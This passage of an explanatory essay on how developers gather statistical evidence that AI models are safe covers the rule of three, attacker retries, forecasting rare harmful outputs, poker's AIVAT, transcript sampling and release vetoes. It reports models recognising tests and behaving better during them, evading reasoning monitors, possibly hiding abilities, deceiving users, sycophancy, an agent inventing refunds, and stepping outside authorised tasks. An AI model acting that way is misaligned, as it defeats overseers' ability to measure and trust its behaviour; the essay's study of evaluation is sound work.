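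Waymo's totals also combine years of software releases, and each new release starts with no miles. The company therefore bases each release decision on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, supported by tests and simulations. In one set of simulations, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The road data show months or years later whether Waymo's approval process has worked.

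### Tests that differ from real use

Waymo counts crashes on the streets where its cars carry passengers, but developers of language models mostly have to write their own tests before release. The rule of three applies to these tests only if they resemble a random sample of real use.

Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are hundreds of messages long, and the model gives dangerous advice in a tenth of those. With 10 million conversations a day, that is 10,000 failures a day. Testing only short conversations would miss all of them, even with a million tests. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to work out its reliability in another.

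Near-duplicate tests also make the bound too low. If a developer produces 1,000 tests by rewording 50 scenarios, and the wording hardly matters, the tests provide little more information than the original 50. The bound is then close to 6% instead of 0.3%. Robert Hyatt's chess matches had the same problem when he replayed 40 starting positions thousands of times.

Some users look for failures on purpose. If a model complies with a forbidden request once in 1,000 attempts, somebody who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of success. In practice attackers need fewer attempts because they learn from the ones that nearly worked. They can also publish whatever succeeds. The Go program KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal that an opponent trained to beat it would do so in 97% of their games. A clean record with ordinary users is similarly weak evidence about how a model will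 respond to a determined attacker.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect tests and behave better during them than in real use. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, so if all 1,000 are clean, the bound on its failure rate there is 3% rather than 0.3%. If it recognises every test, even a million more of the same kind would provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

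AI models appear to be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The problem was already serious with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Transformer reported that Apollo, an outside organisation that tested the model, found that it recognised tests more often and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. Transformer also quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to hide its abilities during a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A few days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack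 of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Researchers often look for test recognition in what a model writes, such as a mention of grading in its reasoning. This probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing about it. But recognising a test does not prove that the model behaves differently as a result.

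### Forecasting rare behaviour

A count of failures does not show how close the passed tests came to failing. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. A developer who sends the request only once will almost certainly see a refusal.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each request would produce a bad output. For a particular harmful sentence, researchers can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear. The team then examined how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

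The growth followed a regular pattern. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, or chances of one in 460 and one in 60. A developer who had seen no failures at all could predict that real use would include a request that produces the output fairly often.

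In general form, if Q(n) is roughly the probability for the worst of *n* requests, the forecast assumes that

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + k × log n.

Jones and colleagues estimate *c* and *k* by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in the test. They tried the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

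The forecast can be off by as much as a factor of ten, which is a large error, but the rule of three gives no estimate of how the model will respond to the worst request. The forecast depends on the test requests coming from the same source as the real ones. In the experiment they did, because another language model wrote them all from the same instructions. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones didn't learn from their failures. If the model recognises the tests, the measured probabilities may be too low before any forecast is made.

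The straight line also has to continue beyond the tested range. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a formula accurate at moderate failure rates would stay accurate at extremely low ones, and the only way to check is to run the larger test. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts up to 90,000 requests in this experiment, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

### Removing luck from poker results

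Developers can also combine counting outcomes with inspecting decisions. In poker, researchers use a record of the players' decisions to make the results less noisy, without having to judge whether the decisions were good.

Luck has a large effect on poker results. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

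Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that corrects each result for luck. Suppose a player is waiting for the last card. A rough estimate puts the player's position at +100 chips if the card is a heart, which has a 20% chance, and at −20 chips otherwise. The average before the card comes is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−20) = 4 chips.

If a heart comes, the player has been lucky by 96 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 96 from the result of the hand. If not, the player has been unlucky by 24 chips, so AIVAT adds 24. These corrections average to zero, because 0.2 × (−96) + 0.8 × 24 = 0. They reduce the effect of luck without favouring either player.

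The corrections average zero even if the estimates are wrong and a heart is really worth only 50 chips, because the chance of a heart is known and the estimates are fixed in advance. Bad estimates remove less of the noise, which makes the verdict less precise, but they cannot bias it. This avoids the main danger of having a weak player review a strong one.

AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for a program's own random choices. A good poker player has to be unpredictable, so a program might bluff a third of the time in a certain situation. If the researchers know that probability, they can correct for whether the program happened to bluff. They also average over the private cards the program might have held, because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

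In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand's result from 26.0 to 8.1 chips. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduced it by a factor of ten. Correcting only for the cards dealt cut the standard deviation to 21.3, which reduced the number of hands needed by only about a third, so most of the gain came from knowing how the program made its decisions. In a more recent evaluation, *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that 5,000 hands with AIVAT were as informative as about 150,000 without it.

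Researchers have to set the estimates before they see the hands. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) adjusted the estimates afterwards, using 10,000 published hands played by Pluribus, a program that had lost chips overall but that AIVAT had correctly shown to be superhuman. They produced overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus was a winning player, and equally overwhelming evidence that it was a losing one. Another set of estimates made all 14 players in the experiment look like big winners, which is impossible because players can only win chips from each other.

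Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands whose estimates are uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce a bias that the original method does not have.

AIVAT makes averages more precise, which helps compare players but does little to rule out a rare disaster. If aircraft engineers had a method that saved as much testing, it would still only reduce Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing to 114,000.

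### Reading a random sample

By reading a random sample of transcripts, a developer can find failures that were scored as successes. If an AI agent broke a rule in 2% of its successful runs, a reviewer who read 150 of those runs at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, since the chance that all 150 are clean is 0.98^150, or 4.8%. More common faults take fewer transcripts to find. Cao and colleagues rejected 27% of the GPT-5 successes they examined in a simulated online shop, so ten chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of including at least one rejected run.

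The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one in 150 transcripts falls to 78%, and they need about 300 transcripts to get back to 95%. A reviewer who sees only the conversation may miss an invented refund that would be obvious from the database. Reviewers also can't rely on the agent's written reasoning to mention every violation.

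The sample also has to be random. An automated monitor can direct reviewers to suspicious runs, which helps them efficiently find the kinds of violation it recognises, but reading only those runs reveals nothing about the violations it misses. Cao and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as the judge, could have checked for missed violations by having people read a random sample of 150 successes it had accepted. If all 150 were clean, the rule of three would put the share of accepted successes containing violations below 2%, apart from any violations the human readers also missed.

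Reading a sample of transcripts works best for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to count. Once reviewers find one, the developer can often write an automatic check and run it on every transcript, much as Stockfish's developers use a fixed set of problems to count missed mates. For very rare failures, reading is even less practical than testing, because reviewers would have to read about 30,000 transcripts without finding a violation to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

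### A veto on release

If a developer combines all its test results into one average, a large gain in ability can hide a loss of honesty. A developer can avoid this by treating safety tests as a veto and not releasing a model that fails them, however well it does on other tests. OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for GPT-6 Astra that applied even before staff could use the model.

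In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers were uneasy about it.

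Test results can give a developer good reason to hold a model back even when the tests are too weak to prove that it is safe. Deceiving users in 50 of 1,000 tests would clearly be such a reason. If the model deceives nobody in those tests, the developer can at best conclude with 95% confidence that its deception rate is below about 0.3%, and that upper bound is higher if the model recognised some of the tests.

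Repeated attempts weaken a veto, as they do in Fishtest, because each new version of an unsafe model has another chance to pass by luck. Training a rejected model on the tests it failed is worse, because the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer in other situations, and repeating the tests would not reveal this. Tests written after training are less prone to this problem. When OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026, it specified which of its alignment tests were written after training.
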